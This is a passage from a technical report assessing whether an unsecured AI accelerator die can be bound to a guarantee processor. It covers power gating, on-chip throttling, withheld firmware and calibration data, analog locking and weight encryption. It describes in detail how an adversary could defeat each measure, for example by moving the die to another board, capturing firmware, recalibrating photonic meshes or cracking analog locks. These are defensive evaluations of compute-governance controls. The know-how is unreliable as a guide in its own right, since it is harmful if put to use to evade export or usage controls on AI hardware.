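Gating works even on a die without built-in support for it, as long as the enclosure is intact. However, a fault in the guarantee processor can stop a legitimate workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that concentrating enforcement in one enclosed processor makes it easier to harden but creates a single point of failure.

The connection between the guarantee processor and the die is harder to secure than the guarantee processor itself. Harrison and colleagues divide the connections on a board into those that cryptography can protect and those that it can't. Two digital processors can prove their identities to each other and then encrypt their traffic. A processor can also use secure boot, or encrypt data before sending it to memory. These methods only work if the components that use the data can perform cryptography. Power regulators,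 analog controls and simple logic can't, so cryptography can't protect a processor's connections to them.

Every signal in the gate is unprotected. An enable pin receives one of two voltages, neither of which carries a signature. A designer could fit a more elaborate regulator that accepts only encrypted commands, but this would not protect the regulator's output, which is still an ordinary supply voltage. Someone inside the enclosure could therefore leave the die in place and power it from another source.

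For functions like these, Harrison and colleagues recommend tamper detection, which has to work continuously if the attacker has the board. For a gate, the enclosure must therefore cover the regulators, the oscillator, any laser and all the wiring between them and the die.

### Why a removed die still works

The reason gating does not survive removal is easier to see if the die is written as a function:

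output = f(x, s, θ)

Here x is everything that reaches the die from outside over time, including power, clock, reset, light, firmware and data. The die's stored state is s, and θ stands for its physical parameters, such as its circuit layout and small manufacturing variations.

For any useful computation, there is a set A of input sequences that make the die perform it correctly. The guarantee processor controls whether the board supplies a sequence from A, but the die's designer fixed A by choosing the die's voltages, clock rates and data formats. The guarantee processor's secret key, k, affects only what the original board does. The function f does not depend on k, so A would be the same if k were different or if there were no guarantee processor.

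If someone moves the die to another board without damaging it, its physical parameters θ don't change. The stored state s either survives the move or can be rewritten, since an unsecured die accepts firmware and settings from anyone. If the new board supplies any sequence in A, the die performs the same computation as before. The signals don't have to match the old ones exactly, because chips tolerate small errors in voltage and frequency.

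The removed die would still work no matter how secure the guarantee processor is, even if its key were impossible to extract and its software had no bugs.

Harrison and colleagues explain why this helps an attacker so much. Features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip, so attacks on boards need much cheaper tools and less reverse engineering. Good security design makes attacks on the board useless and forces the attacker to go after the chip. Their main example is Microsoft's Xbox. The first model sent secret boot code and a key unencrypted across the board, and hackers read them. The Xbox One's main chip treats every signal from outside as untrusted, and Harrison and colleagues know of no board-level modification that defeats it.

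Because the die has no built-in security, all protection must come from the board. Harrison and colleagues mention moving a chip to another board as one step in a sophisticated attempt to extract its secrets. This die holds no secrets, so an adversary who successfully moves it to another board faces no further defenses.

### Three ways out

A die removed from its board still works elsewhere because another board can supply its inputs, it accepts inputs from any board, and removal leaves it intact. A binding has to change at least one of these facts.

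A defender can make some necessary input hard to reproduce. The guarantee processor might withhold firmware or calibration data, or hold the only key to encrypted model weights. This may need no change to the die. But once an adversary has the missing input in a usable form, the die will accept it from any board.

The designer can instead make the die check its board, for example by requiring a reply that only the right guarantee processor can compute, or a licence like the one in Petrie's on-chip design. In the notation above, this changes f so that A depends on a key. The check needs a circuit on the die, or at least one that an adversary can't easily separate from the die.

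The remaining option is to make removal destroy the die, which changes θ. A tamper response might damage the circuits when someone opens the enclosure.

A die that checks its board must also withstand a hostile board, which can manipulate the die's voltage as well as the clock and reset lines that the guarantee processor used for gating. The Xbox 360 had secure boot, but attackers slowed its processor through the clock controls and sent a very brief reset pulse during a signature check, which made the check pass. According to Harrison and colleagues, Microsoft finally stopped this with random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset signal on the processor die.

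### Companion electronics as an obstacle

The argument above assumes that another board can supply the right signals. This seems safe for a digital chip but is weaker for a photonic die, which may need lasers, stable bias voltages and dozens of fast converters. Digital-to-analog converters (DACs) turn numbers into the voltages that drive the modulators. At the output, amplifiers strengthen the photodiodes' currents and analog-to-digital converters (ADCs) turn them back into numbers. If these parts are hard enough to obtain, someone who removes the die might gain little, even though the die has no security checks of its own.

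They certainly make up much of the system. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) estimates the area and power of each part. The shares and converter power in the next table follow from its central estimates for one channel handling a billion 8-bit samples a second.

| Part | Area (mm²) | Share of interface area | Power (mW) |
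|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 0.04 | 12% | about 4 |
| Laser | 0.10 | 30% | depends on optical losses |
| Modulator | 0.04 | 12% | not estimated separately |
| Photodiode | 0.01 | 3% | not estimated separately |
| Amplifier | 0.08 | 24% | 30 |
| ADC | 0.06 | 18% | about 4 |

The modulators and photodiodes are normally on the optical die, but the converters, amplifiers and lasers, which take up 85% of the interface area, may be elsewhere. In a microring weight bank, a common design, each weight needs only about 0.0009 square millimetres. For a 64 by 64 matrix, the converters, amplifiers and lasers would occupy about 72% of the total area, including the weights. If they are elsewhere, an adversary who took only the optical die would leave most of the hardware behind.

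The power estimates vary more. Zhu and colleagues simulated three families of photonic processor and found that converting signals between electronics and light, mainly in the DACs and modulators, used more energy than the lasers or moving data. In *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, the interface electronics and laser use only about 3.3 of the design's 14.1 watts, or 23%, because the heaters use so much. That design allows 100 milliwatts for an ADC that takes a billion samples a second, whereas *Green Light* (2026) allows 2.55 milliwatts for an equally fast one. Differences in resolution may explain part of this gap. All these figures are estimates or simulations of designs, so they indicate only roughly how much equipment an adversary would need, and they don't show what it would cost.

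Meyer and colleagues provide better evidence on whether the equipment is obtainable. They drove their die with an evaluation board, a ready-made product that engineers buy to try out a chip, so no secret factory is needed to make companion electronics for a photonic die. Their board had fast converters built in, and other companies supplied the optical splitter, amplifier and wavelength filter. The system fits in a standard server-rack housing and runs ordinary neural networks, with 98.1% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

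This example is limited because Meyer and colleagues knew which signals their die needed, while an outsider might have to work them out. It also involves only nine inputs and three outputs, whereas Lightmatter's processor has four cores of 128 by 128. Driving that many channels from outside would take a purpose-built board or a large stack of evaluation boards.

An adversary can also use worse electronics. In the model Zhu and colleagues use, a converter's power rises in proportion to its sampling rate and doubles with each extra bit of precision, so 6-bit converters would use a quarter of the power of 8-bit ones. The adversary can reduce the effect of noise by repeating a calculation and averaging the results. Meyer and colleagues measured an error of 19.4% from single calculations and 10.9% after averaging four. Averaging four calculations cuts the speed by three-quarters, but the die is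 still usable.

Most of the cost of companion electronics is the one-off cost of working out the signals, choosing a laser and designing a converter board. Converters, lasers and the work of attaching optical fibres add a cost for each die. Meyer and colleagues' system lost about 44% of the light even with careful alignment, and the glue raised the loss to about 60%. An adversary who had to attach fibres to thousands of dies would probably ruin some of them.

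An owner can avoid many of these per-die costs by salvaging the laser, converters and temperature controller from the original board along with the die, much as the GPU workshops move memory chips along with the GPU. In Meyer and colleagues' system, the chip sits on a small carrier board that connects to the rest by cables, so the owner could unplug it without desoldering anything. A defender could make the enclosure destroy the laser and converters when someone opens it. In the previous section's illustrative cost model, replacing them would have to add about $4,900 a die before reuse stopped being worthwhile at every scale.

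In more integrated products, much of the electronics comes off the board with the die. Lightmatter puts six chips in one package, including the photonic cores and the digital dies that control them. Physics World reports that each core contains all the optical components and mixed-signal circuits it needs to operate. The processor uses 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Listing optical power separately suggests that an adversary would still need to supply light from outside. At the 9% to 35% laser efficiencies that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give, that would take roughly 5 to 18 watts of electricity, which is not much of an obstacle. They also describe IBM's 64-core analog electronic chip as fully integrated, so its converters presumably come off the board with it too.

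The obstacle also shrinks relative to the computing power at stake as photonic dies improve. In an n-by-n core, the number of multiplications per step grows with n², while the number of converters and amplifiers grows roughly with n. A core with ten times as many channels needs about ten times the electronics but does a hundred times as many multiplications per step. Meyer and colleagues' processor performs only 0.022 trillion operations a second per watt, against about 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200, so few people would steal one for its computing power. The photonic dies worth stealing will probably be larger, and so will need less companion electronics per unit of computing power.

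Companion electronics may therefore protect a small stock of unusual dies for some time, but they are not a binding.

### Throttling built into the chip

A limit inside the chip can't be left behind on the old board. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, propose circuits that slow a GPU while it is running. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre accelerator, and looked for parts of its memory system that a small circuit could restrict. They chose four controls:

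- the usable size of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares
- the delay in reaching that cache
- the rate at which the cache sends data back
- the number of simultaneous accesses to the smaller memory inside each computing unit

The controls can be selective in a way that gating a board's power cannot. Language models work in two phases: prefill, when they process the prompt, and decode, when they generate the answer. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size by disabling parts of it reduced prefill performance by 80% and decode by only 3%. Making the cache eight times slower to reach did almost exactly the reverse. Each control needs at most about 10,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. After a change, performance settled within about 80,000 clock cycles at most, or roughly 57 microseconds at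 the A100's normal speed. (Ma and Forzani give 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip in converting the units.)

They also tested slowing the clock of the chip's internal network to an eighth of its normal speed, which cut prefill performance by 87% and decode performance by 59%. Ma and Forzani consider this a valid option but a coarse one, because it affects all kinds of work. A guarantee processor that slows the reference clock from the board would have the same problem, and it would lose control of the die once the die was off the board.

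Their threat model allows a human attacker physical access to the chip but assumes that nobody can alter its hardware. Moving the die to another board doesn't alter that hardware, so the throttling circuits would survive the move.

Whether a throttle on the die would still limit it after removal depends on what activates the throttle. Ma and Forzani want a chip that normally runs at full speed and slows down only when something triggers the throttle. The trigger might come from a detector on the chip or from an outside authority, and the chip must cryptographically validate any outside trigger. An adversary's board would never pass on an outside trigger, so the removed die would run at full speed even with its throttle intact.

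A designer could fix this by reversing the default, so that the die starts slow and speeds up only after it receives a valid, recent licence. An unsecured die would then need an on-die licence check as well as the throttle, because any board could drive an ordinary "go faster" pin.

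## Withholding firmware and calibration data

Information is easier to keep secret than a supply voltage or a clock rate. A guarantee processor could hold the firmware the die needs to start, or the calibration data it needs to compute accurately, and release them only while the rules allow the die to run.

Withholding firmware or calibration data does not strongly bind an unsecured die to the guarantee processor. Every die of a design uses the same firmware, so one leaked copy would let all of them run without the processor. Calibration data is a better binding because it can differ for every die, but it consists of measurements of the die itself, which whoever holds the die can usually repeat.

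### Firmware under a key from the enclosure

Suppose a die has no permanent program, so the board must load firmware into it at every power-on before the die can do anything useful. The guarantee processor stores only an encrypted copy of that firmware. The decryption key comes from a physical unclonable function (PUF) in the enclosure, a structure whose random manufacturing differences yield a key that is hard to copy. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a conductive mesh inside the enclosure wall as the PUF, since its electrical properties differ between enclosures.

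At the factory, the guarantee processor measures the mesh, derives a key from the measurements, encrypts the firmware with it, and deletes the key. At each startup, it measures the mesh again, derives the same key, decrypts the firmware, and sends it to the die. If someone has cut through the mesh, the measurements change, so the processor derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt the firmware.

This protection needs no battery, since nothing has to monitor the mesh while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne note, though, that deriving the key may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so a designer would probably want active sensors as well. They also note that the key material travels along wires and sits in registers whenever the guarantee processor derives it, and an attacker with good enough equipment could read it there. PUFs that can produce many keys,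 to avoid reading out the same one repeatedly, don't help much here because the stored firmware needs the same key at every start. A better defence might be to lay out the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires without first destroying the PUF.

### One copy unlocks every die

Even a perfect PUF protects only the copy inside its own enclosure. Petrie and Aarne note that a sophisticated adversary would need to acquire the firmware only once to unlock all of its devices, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The company that assembles and tests the boards may have a copy too. Everyone who has ever had access to the firmware would have to keep it secret for as long as the accelerators are useful.

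An unsecured die makes this worse because it can only accept unencrypted firmware. A chip with a root of trust can hold a decryption key, so its firmware can stay encrypted until it is inside the chip. For an unsecured die, the guarantee processor must decrypt the firmware first and send it across the board, much as the first Xbox sent its secret boot code. Anyone who records that traffic once has a complete copy of the firmware.

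To record the firmware, an adversary would have to reach the wiring without damaging the mesh, which may be very difficult. But the adversary can fail many times. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, an adversary with 5,000 accelerators would expect to open about 100 enclosures, or 2% of its stock, before getting the firmware. Erasing the firmware doesn't damage a die, so the dies from the failed attempts also become usable once one attempt succeeds.

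Varying the firmware doesn't fix this. The manufacturer could issue a new version every month, but an unsecured die doesn't check version numbers and will run an old version indefinitely. The manufacturer could also compile a slightly different program for each board, but any die would accept any of the programs.

An adversary without the original firmware can try to write a replacement. This might be fairly easy for a die that only needs some timing settings, and very hard for one with several internal processors and an undocumented instruction set. In either case the work only has to be done once, so it adds almost nothing to the cost per die for a state with a large stock. Withholding firmware is still worth doing, since it is cheap and might stop a thief or a small company.

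### What an analog in-memory chip needs

A secret that differed for every die would be more useful, and analog chips seem to have one. In the previous section's notation, A is the set of inputs that make a die compute correctly, and θ stands for the die's physical parameters. A is practically the same for every copy of a digital design, but in an analog design it depends on θ, so the settings that suit one die can be wrong for another.

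*A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh et al., 2022) describes an IBM analog chip with 64 cores, each containing a 256 by 256 grid of weights. Each row of a grid has its own analog-to-digital converter, for a total of 16,384. Manufacturing differences make each converter behave slightly differently, so each has adjustments for its offset (a nonzero reading when it should be zero), its gain (how steeply the reading rises with the current) and its nonlinearity. With one setting for each adjustment, a chip has about 49,000 settings.

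IBM's team calibrated the converters once and used the same settings for every neural network they ran. The chip stores these settings, which is convenient in an ordinary product. But if the storage keeps its contents without power, anyone who removes the die from the board also takes the settings, which weakens the die's tie to the guarantee processor. A designer who wanted to withhold the settings would have to keep them off the die and load them at each start into registers that lose their contents when the power is off.

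There are far more cells that hold weights. IBM's chip uses four phase-change memory devices for each of its 4.2 million weights. The conductance of each device depends on how much of its material is crystalline. In *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription*, a speech model with 45 million weights uses more than 140 million devices. Every device responds a little differently to a programming pulse, but the chip needs no stored calibration data to correct for this, so a guarantee processor would have nothing to withhold. To write a weight, the chip sends a pulse, reads the resulting conductance and corrects the next pulse, up to 30 times, until the reading is close enough. An adversary could load a different model with the same routine, which would find the right pulses for each cell.

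The conductances then drift. Le Gallo and colleagues give the usual formula:

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−ν)

Here G(t₀) is the conductance at a starting time t₀, and ν is the drift exponent, which varies from device to device. Multiplying each core's output by a factor corrects for the average drift, though not for the differences between devices. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) presents a simple way to find the factor. The chip keeps a few columns of cells with known starting conductances, reads their total current from time to time and compares it with the original value. This method requires no record of when the chip was programmed and no assumption about how the conductances change.

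Out-of-date settings can greatly reduce accuracy. Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated ResNet-50, an image classifier that scores 76.1% with exact arithmetic. They corrected it with an existing method, AdaBS, one second after programming, then made no further corrections for five days. Accuracy fell to 7.2% on phase-change memory and 42.7% on resistive memory, which also stores weights as conductances. When they repeated the correction at the time of use, AdaBS came within 5.2 and 13.5 percentage points, respectively, of their own more accurate method.

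Drift could make a stolen set of calibration corrections outdated within days, but an adversary who has the die can compute new ones.

Karfakis and Gupta's method also leaves fewer settings to steal. It rearranges the weights and inputs mathematically before the chip is programmed, so that no large value dominates, and then reverses the rearrangement digitally. With 6-bit converters on simulated resistive memory, ViT-B/16, another image classifier, scored 37.4% without this treatment and 82.9% with it, against 84.5% in exact arithmetic. (Both versions used calibrated converter ranges, so 37.4% isn't the accuracy of an uncalibrated die.) The method needs only one weight scale and one converter range for each array of 512 by 512 cells, while a more conventional design might need them for each of the 512 columns. It also estimates the ranges in advance, without measuring the chip. The simulation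 probably assumes that someone has already trimmed the individual converters, because it counts only the resolution left after their noise and nonlinearity, so some die-specific data would remain, though much less.

### What a photonic mesh needs

Many photonic processors multiply matrices with a mesh of Mach–Zehnder interferometers. Each interferometer splits light between two paths, heats one path to delay its light slightly, and recombines the light. How far one light wave lags behind the other, called the phase difference, determines how much light leaves through each output. A second heater usually adjusts the phase of the light leaving the interferometer.

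Tiny manufacturing differences add an unknown phase to every path. *High-fidelity and polarization-insensitive universal photonic processors fabricated by femtosecond laser writing* models the phase φ that a heater produces as

φ = φ₀ + αI²(1 + βI²)

where I is the current through the heater, φ₀ is the offset from manufacturing, α is the strength of the heater's effect, and β corrects for the change in the heater's resistance as it warms up. That makes three numbers per heater. A simpler model in *Spatially resolving amplitude and phase of light* (2022) has 1 + 2k unknowns, apparently two offsets for each of k interferometers and one coefficient that all the heaters share.

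A standard rectangular mesh with N inputs has N(N−1)/2 interferometers, or 28 for 8 inputs and 8,128 for 128. With two heaters per interferometer and three numbers per heater, the larger mesh would need about 49,000 numbers, roughly as many as IBM's chip needs for its converters.

The heaters also warm their neighbours, an effect called thermal crosstalk. In *Programmable four-photon graph states on a silicon chip*, each milliwatt dissipated elsewhere on the chip shifted the phase by 0.003 radians, and the estimated average error was 0.065 or 0.12 radians depending on the configuration. The right current for one heater therefore depends on how much power the others dissipate. Microrings, small loops that each respond to one wavelength, are also sensitive to temperature. The resonance of a silicon ring moves by about 80 picometres per degree Celsius, according to *Emerging integrated photonic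 neural network technologies for artificial intelligence*. Calibration data for rings can be a table. The one in *Photonic fully-connected hybrid beamforming using microring weight banks* lists the heater currents for each phase the user might want, with 5 bits of precision.

An optical switch from AIST, a Japanese research institute, shows roughly how far an uncalibrated die is from working. Suzuki, Konoike and colleagues (2025), in *Large-scale silicon photonics switches for AI/ML interconnections*, estimate that it uses 27.3 watts with all its ports connected, of which 26 watts correct the initial phase errors of its 2,048 interferometers and 1.3 watts do the switching. Wiring up both arms of each interferometer would reduce the total to about 10 watts. A photonic processor with errors that large and no corrections would multiply by essentially the wrong matrix.

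Electronics on the control board supply the currents in AIST's switch, and probably in most photonic processors that keep electronics and optics apart. Someone who takes only the optical die leaves the calibration data behind. In this respect, photonic dies are better suited to withholding calibration data than in-memory chips that store their own settings.

### Recalibrating without the factory's data

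Withholding calibration data protects a removed die only if the person holding it can't calibrate it again. Because the data describe the die itself, that person may be able to recover them by examining it, which wouldn't work for a cryptographic key because a key can be any random number.

The clearest evidence comes from a Technical University of Munich paper, *Local Variance-Based Calibration of Programmable Photonic Interferometer Meshes* (Elmas, Litvin and Nötzel, 2026). The researchers took a commercially calibrated photonic processor with 8 inputs and 28 interferometers, set its heaters at random, and recalibrated it from scratch, measuring only the brightness of the output light.

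Their method relies on two special settings of an interferometer, one that sends each input straight through and one that swaps the two. At either setting, the brightness of an output doesn't depend on the relative phase of the incoming light. At any other setting the two inputs interfere, so the brightness fluctuates when that phase changes. The size of the fluctuation is

σ = AB|sin θᵢ|√C

where A and B are the strengths of the two inputs, θᵢ is the interferometer's internal phase, and C depends on which incoming phases the experimenter tries. The fluctuation vanishes at θᵢ = 0 and θᵢ = π whatever the values of A, B and C, as long as none of them is zero. The experimenter therefore doesn't need to know the input strengths, the phases, or how any heater responds to a voltage. Five random heater settings were enough for each interferometer.

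The remaining errors were within about 0.2 radians for a typical interferometer and 0.1 radians for a typical output heater. Elmas and colleagues then programmed the chip with a 4 by 4 Hadamard matrix, a standard test matrix whose entries all have the same size. The outputs were more even and more stable than with the manufacturer's calibration, so these users would have lost nothing if the manufacturer had withheld its data.

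The experiment has limits as a model of an adversary. The chip was in a temperature-controlled housing, with its laser, fibres, heater drivers and light detectors all working, and Elmas and colleagues knew the layout of the mesh. Someone with only the die would first have to build or salvage that equipment. The test also covered one small matrix, with light entering through one input, rather than a neural network. A mesh with thousands of interferometers would have more crosstalk and accumulated error.

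Users of photonic chips routinely recalibrate them. *Emulation of coherent absorption of Fock-state quantum light* reports calibrating its chip before every measurement run. Conventional calibration requires isolating individual interferometers, but designing a mesh to make that impossible may not prevent recalibration. In a standard 8-input mesh, 14 of the 28 interferometers already cannot be isolated, and Elmas and colleagues still calibrated them.

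For analog electronic chips the evidence is less direct, because the people who recalibrate them are mostly their designers. The measurements are simple, though. In *Compute-in-Memory Implementation of State Space Models for Event Sequence Processing* (2025), the procedure is to compare measured outputs with the correct ones and fit a slope and an offset for each converter. Le Gallo and colleagues sent 2,048 random inputs to each core to estimate all 65,536 weights that the core had actually stored. An outsider would also have to find out how to access the adjustments inside each converter, but the method is the same for every die of the design.

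An adversary also doesn't have to calibrate perfectly, because neural networks tolerate some error and training can increase that tolerance. IBM's team trained a network with noise added to its weights, and it correctly classified 92.81% of a set of small photographs on the chip, compared with 93.67% in software.

### How long it takes, and why makers want it faster

AIST's switch took about 20 hours to calibrate, mostly because the computer, control electronics and power meters communicated slowly. Suzuki and colleagues estimate that faster electronics and a recently published algorithm, which needs an average of 7.2 measurements per interferometer, would cut this to about 120 seconds. A switch has easier requirements than a processor, but a processor's mesh consists of the same kind of interferometer, so these times are a reasonable guide.

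Elmas and colleagues expect that their method could save more time by calibrating a whole layer of the mesh's interferometers at once. For a mesh with N inputs, this would ideally be about N/2 times faster than calibrating them one by one, or about 64 times faster with 128 inputs.

Analog converters are also time-consuming to calibrate, according to *AnalogNets* (2021), because each one must be calibrated individually. The paper rules out repeating this for every layer of a network during use, but an adversary only has to do it once per die. If each of the IBM chip's converters took a second, calibrating the whole chip would take about four and a half hours.

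A manufacturer has to calibrate every die it sells, so slow calibration is expensive and designers make calibration as easy as they can. AIST's group chose its switch layout partly because it lets them calibrate each element by monitoring the output ports. The four-photon chip has small taps that divert 2% of the light for calibration. The circuit in *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) corrects its own converters' offset. It does this with three dedicated rows of memory cells while it computes, so a guarantee processor would have no converter offsets to withhold from a die like that.

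Each of these improvements also makes a removed die cheaper to reuse. A regulator could ask a manufacturer to keep calibration slow, but the manufacturer would then bear the extra cost on every unit it made, while an adversary would bear it only on the dies it removed.

The factory might get around this by measuring the die through test connections that it cuts before sale, so that nobody could repeat the measurements later. This might make recalibration much harder for settings that never change. But photonic and phase-change chips drift, so the guarantee processor would have to correct them inside the enclosure through the remaining connections, which an adversary could also use. Elmas and colleagues needed only the chip's ordinary inputs, outputs and heaters.

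### Locks made from bias and tuning settings

A designer can also deliberately make the settings secret. Analog locking adds a key to an analog circuit, which works properly only when the key sets the right bias voltages, bias currents or transistor sizes. It grew out of logic locking, a similar technique for digital circuits, and is mainly meant to stop factories and counterfeiters from copying designs. On an accelerator, the guarantee processor could hold the key and supply it each time the accelerator starts.

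Acharya, Chowdhury and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Genes*, describe four types of analog locking. The first produces the correct bias only when given the right key. The second replaces a transistor with a grid of smaller ones that the key switches on or off. The third mixes transistors with different threshold voltages. The fourth puts a small analog neural network on the die, which produces the correct bias only when it receives the right analog inputs.

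They attacked the first two types with an automated search and recovered either the key or the hidden settings of every benchmark circuit within two minutes. The time grew only linearly with the key's length, whereas each extra bit in a good digital cipher's key doubles the work of trying every key. They also attacked a radio receiver whose 512-bit key included 40 bits that locked an internal timing circuit. They found those 40 bits within five minutes, using only the receiver's final output.

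The bias-hiding scheme is weak because an analog circuit with nearly the right bias often produces nearly the right output, so an attacker can improve guesses step by step. With a cipher, a key that is wrong by one bit gives no hint that it is close. Analog circuits also have to work despite manufacturing variation, which makes it difficult to design one that fails for every key except one. In this scheme, several different keys could give acceptable performance.

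The attack needs the circuit's design and one unlocked chip to compare against. An accelerator's owner could probably get both. The owner already has working accelerators, and Acharya and colleagues note that analog chips are easier to reverse-engineer than digital ones because they have fewer and larger transistors. An AI accelerator has far more circuitry than their benchmark circuits, so the search could take much longer than a few minutes, although many of its converters are identical, which could shorten it.

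*Utilizing Layout Effects for Analog Logic Locking* (2024) proposes a newer analog lock, and its bibliography is fairly representative of the field. It lists a scheme by Vaibhav Venugopal Rao and Ioannis Savidis that protects analog circuits by hiding their bias settings, and a paper by the same two researchers and Kyle Juretus on the security vulnerabilities of such circuits. It also lists another group's papers on both building and breaking analog locks. A newer lock may resist the published attacks, but a regulator should be wary of relying on one for the life of an accelerator.

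Like a root of trust, an analog lock can't help with existing dies. If all dies of a design share one key, an attacker has to find it only once, as with firmware. A designer who can change the die could instead add a cryptographic check, which would be much stronger.

### A shared secret and a per-die task compared

The cost model from earlier in the report, F/(N×y) + c/y, helps show the difference between firmware and calibration. This example uses the same invented starting figures, with a one-off cost F of $5 million, a per-die cost c of $400 and a yield y of 0.8. It also assumes two further one-off costs, $2 million to obtain the firmware and $1 million to develop a calibration method. An automatic calibration bench is assumed to cost $10 an hour to run, including the equipment and some supervision. The calibration times are AIST's 20 hours and 120 seconds.

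If calibration takes 20 hours, it adds $200 to c, or $250 per working die after allowing for yield. If it takes 120 seconds, it adds about 42 cents per working die.

| What the guarantee processor withholds | 100 dies | 5,000 dies | 100,000 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $63,000 | $1,750 | $563 |
| Firmware | $88,000 | $2,250 | $588 |
| Calibration data, 20 hours to replace | $75,750 | $2,250 | $825 |
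| Calibration data, 120 seconds to replace | $75,500 | $2,000 | $575 |

Withholding firmware is the best of these measures at 100 dies, where most of the cost is one-off. At 100,000 dies, that cost is spread over so many dies that withholding firmware adds only $25 to the cost of each working die, while slow calibration adds about $263. If calibration takes only two minutes, it has nearly the same weakness as firmware, because almost all of its remaining cost is the one-off cost of developing the method.

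Even slow calibration isn't expensive enough to prevent reuse. At the earlier substitute price of $6,600, calibration would have to add about $4,900 to c before reuse stopped being worthwhile at every scale. At $10 an hour, that is about 20 days of bench time per die.

The time might matter more than the money. Calibrating 100,000 dies for 20 hours each takes 2 million bench-hours, so a state would need about 230 benches running nonstop to finish within a year. At 120 seconds per die, one bench could finish in less than five months.

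### Erasing the calibration constants

The guarantee processor can also erase the calibration constants when its sensors detect tampering. If it stores them encrypted under the enclosure's PUF key, opening the enclosure makes them unreadable even if the power is off. Unlike wiping a signing key, either method stops an unsecured die from computing accurately, at least until someone replaces the constants.

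This response also limits the harm from a false alarm. Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare because they disrupt legitimate work, and one that destroyed an accelerator would be very expensive. If the response only erases constants, the owner loses the time it takes to restore or remeasure them, so the designer can make the sensors more sensitive.

Keeping a backup of the constants creates a new risk, because one employee who copied the manufacturer's database could free every die in the stock from its guarantee processor. Firmware has the same problem. With 49,000 settings per die at two bytes each, the data for 100,000 dies would take up about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The manufacturer could avoid this risk by deleting its copy after loading the constants into the enclosure, but a trusted technician would then have to recalibrate the die after a false alarm.

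The constants must also exist nowhere else that an adversary can reach. If a die stores its settings in permanent memory, they stay with it when it is removed, so the guarantee processor would have to overwrite that memory before losing contact with the die. Even while the enclosure is intact, the settings reach an unsecured die as readable signals, and on a photonic die they are the currents in its heaters. Someone who measured those currents without setting off the sensors would have the constants for that die, but not for any other.

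## Encrypting model weights before loading

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer can store them encrypted and give the key only to the guarantee processor, which decrypts them each time it loads the model. Someone who takes the die to another board then has only the encrypted copy, and running the model with it produces meaningless output.

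Encrypting the weights protects the model well but does little to control the die, because the die's new owner can load a different model. Some very capable models are free to download.

### Where the weights become readable

Weights start in storage, pass through the server's main processor and cross the board to the accelerator's memory. From there they move in small portions to the circuits that do the arithmetic. They can stay encrypted for most of this route, but the arithmetic needs unencrypted numbers, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains. Homomorphic encryption lets a chip compute on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI models at the necessary scale and speed.

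A designer therefore has to choose where to decrypt the weights, and everything after that point carries them in readable form.

| Where decryption happens | Where the weights are readable | What the compute die needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protected area of the server's main processor | Link to the accelerator, board wiring, package | Nothing |
| Guarantee processor on the board | Wiring from there to the package, package | Nothing |
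| Companion chip in the package | Connections inside the package, compute die | Nothing, but the package needs a new design |
| Compute die | Inside the die | A decryption circuit and a safe way to receive the key |

A compute die without built-in security can't decrypt model weights, so they must reach it unencrypted over the last link. A companion chip that decrypts the weights inside the die's package shortens this link and forces an adversary to open the package to reach it.

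Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe how the key can reach the trusted environment that decrypts the weights. The developer keeps the key on a separate server. The trusted environment sends that server an attestation and a temporary public key. If the attestation matches the approved software, the server uses the temporary key to encrypt the weights' key, so only the trusted environment can recover it. A guarantee processor could request the key in the same way, but its attestation would cover only itself. An unsecured die can't sign anything, so the developer would depend on the enclosure to ensure that the weights went to the right die and nowhere else.

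Engineers can also attach an accelerator without built-in security to a trusted environment on the server's main processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this arrangement "not airtight" because the weights cross to the accelerator unencrypted. They say a secure version would need memory encryption and isolation inside the accelerator, with its debugging features turned off; an unsecured die may offer none of these protections.

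Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) warn in *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* that an adversary can steal a whole model by recording the readable traffic between an accelerator and its external memory chips. Accelerators with HBM keep this traffic inside the package, where it is harder to reach.

Software can sometimes read the weights too, and an enclosure does not protect against this. Feng, Feng and colleagues point out in *sNPU* that data inside an accelerator stays unencrypted even when its external memory is encrypted. They cite LeftoverLocals, a vulnerability in products from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm that let one program recover data another had left in an accelerator's local memory.

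As with firmware, an adversary needs only one readable copy of the weights, because the same weights work on every die of the design. But unlike with firmware, each new model gives the developer another chance to keep the weights secret, because the adversary would have to steal each model separately.

### What Graphcore had to add

An experimental version of an accelerator from the British company Graphcore shows what a die needs to decrypt weights itself. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos et al., 2023) describes extensions to Graphcore's GC200 Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU) that keep code and data encrypted everywhere except inside the chip.

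The IPU was a convenient chip to start with. It has about 900 megabytes of memory on the die, divided among 1,472 cores, and it exchanges data with the outside only at set points in a program. Traffic between a core and its memory never leaves the die, so the designers didn't need to encrypt it. They added:

- a separate security chip on the board, which holds a secret unique to that board, signs attestations and manages the keys
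- a trusted mode, in which the server can't read or change the IPU's memory or settings
- four encryption engines on the die, fast enough to keep up with the server connection

The on-die additions took up less than 1% of the chip and required no changes to its computing cores or memory.

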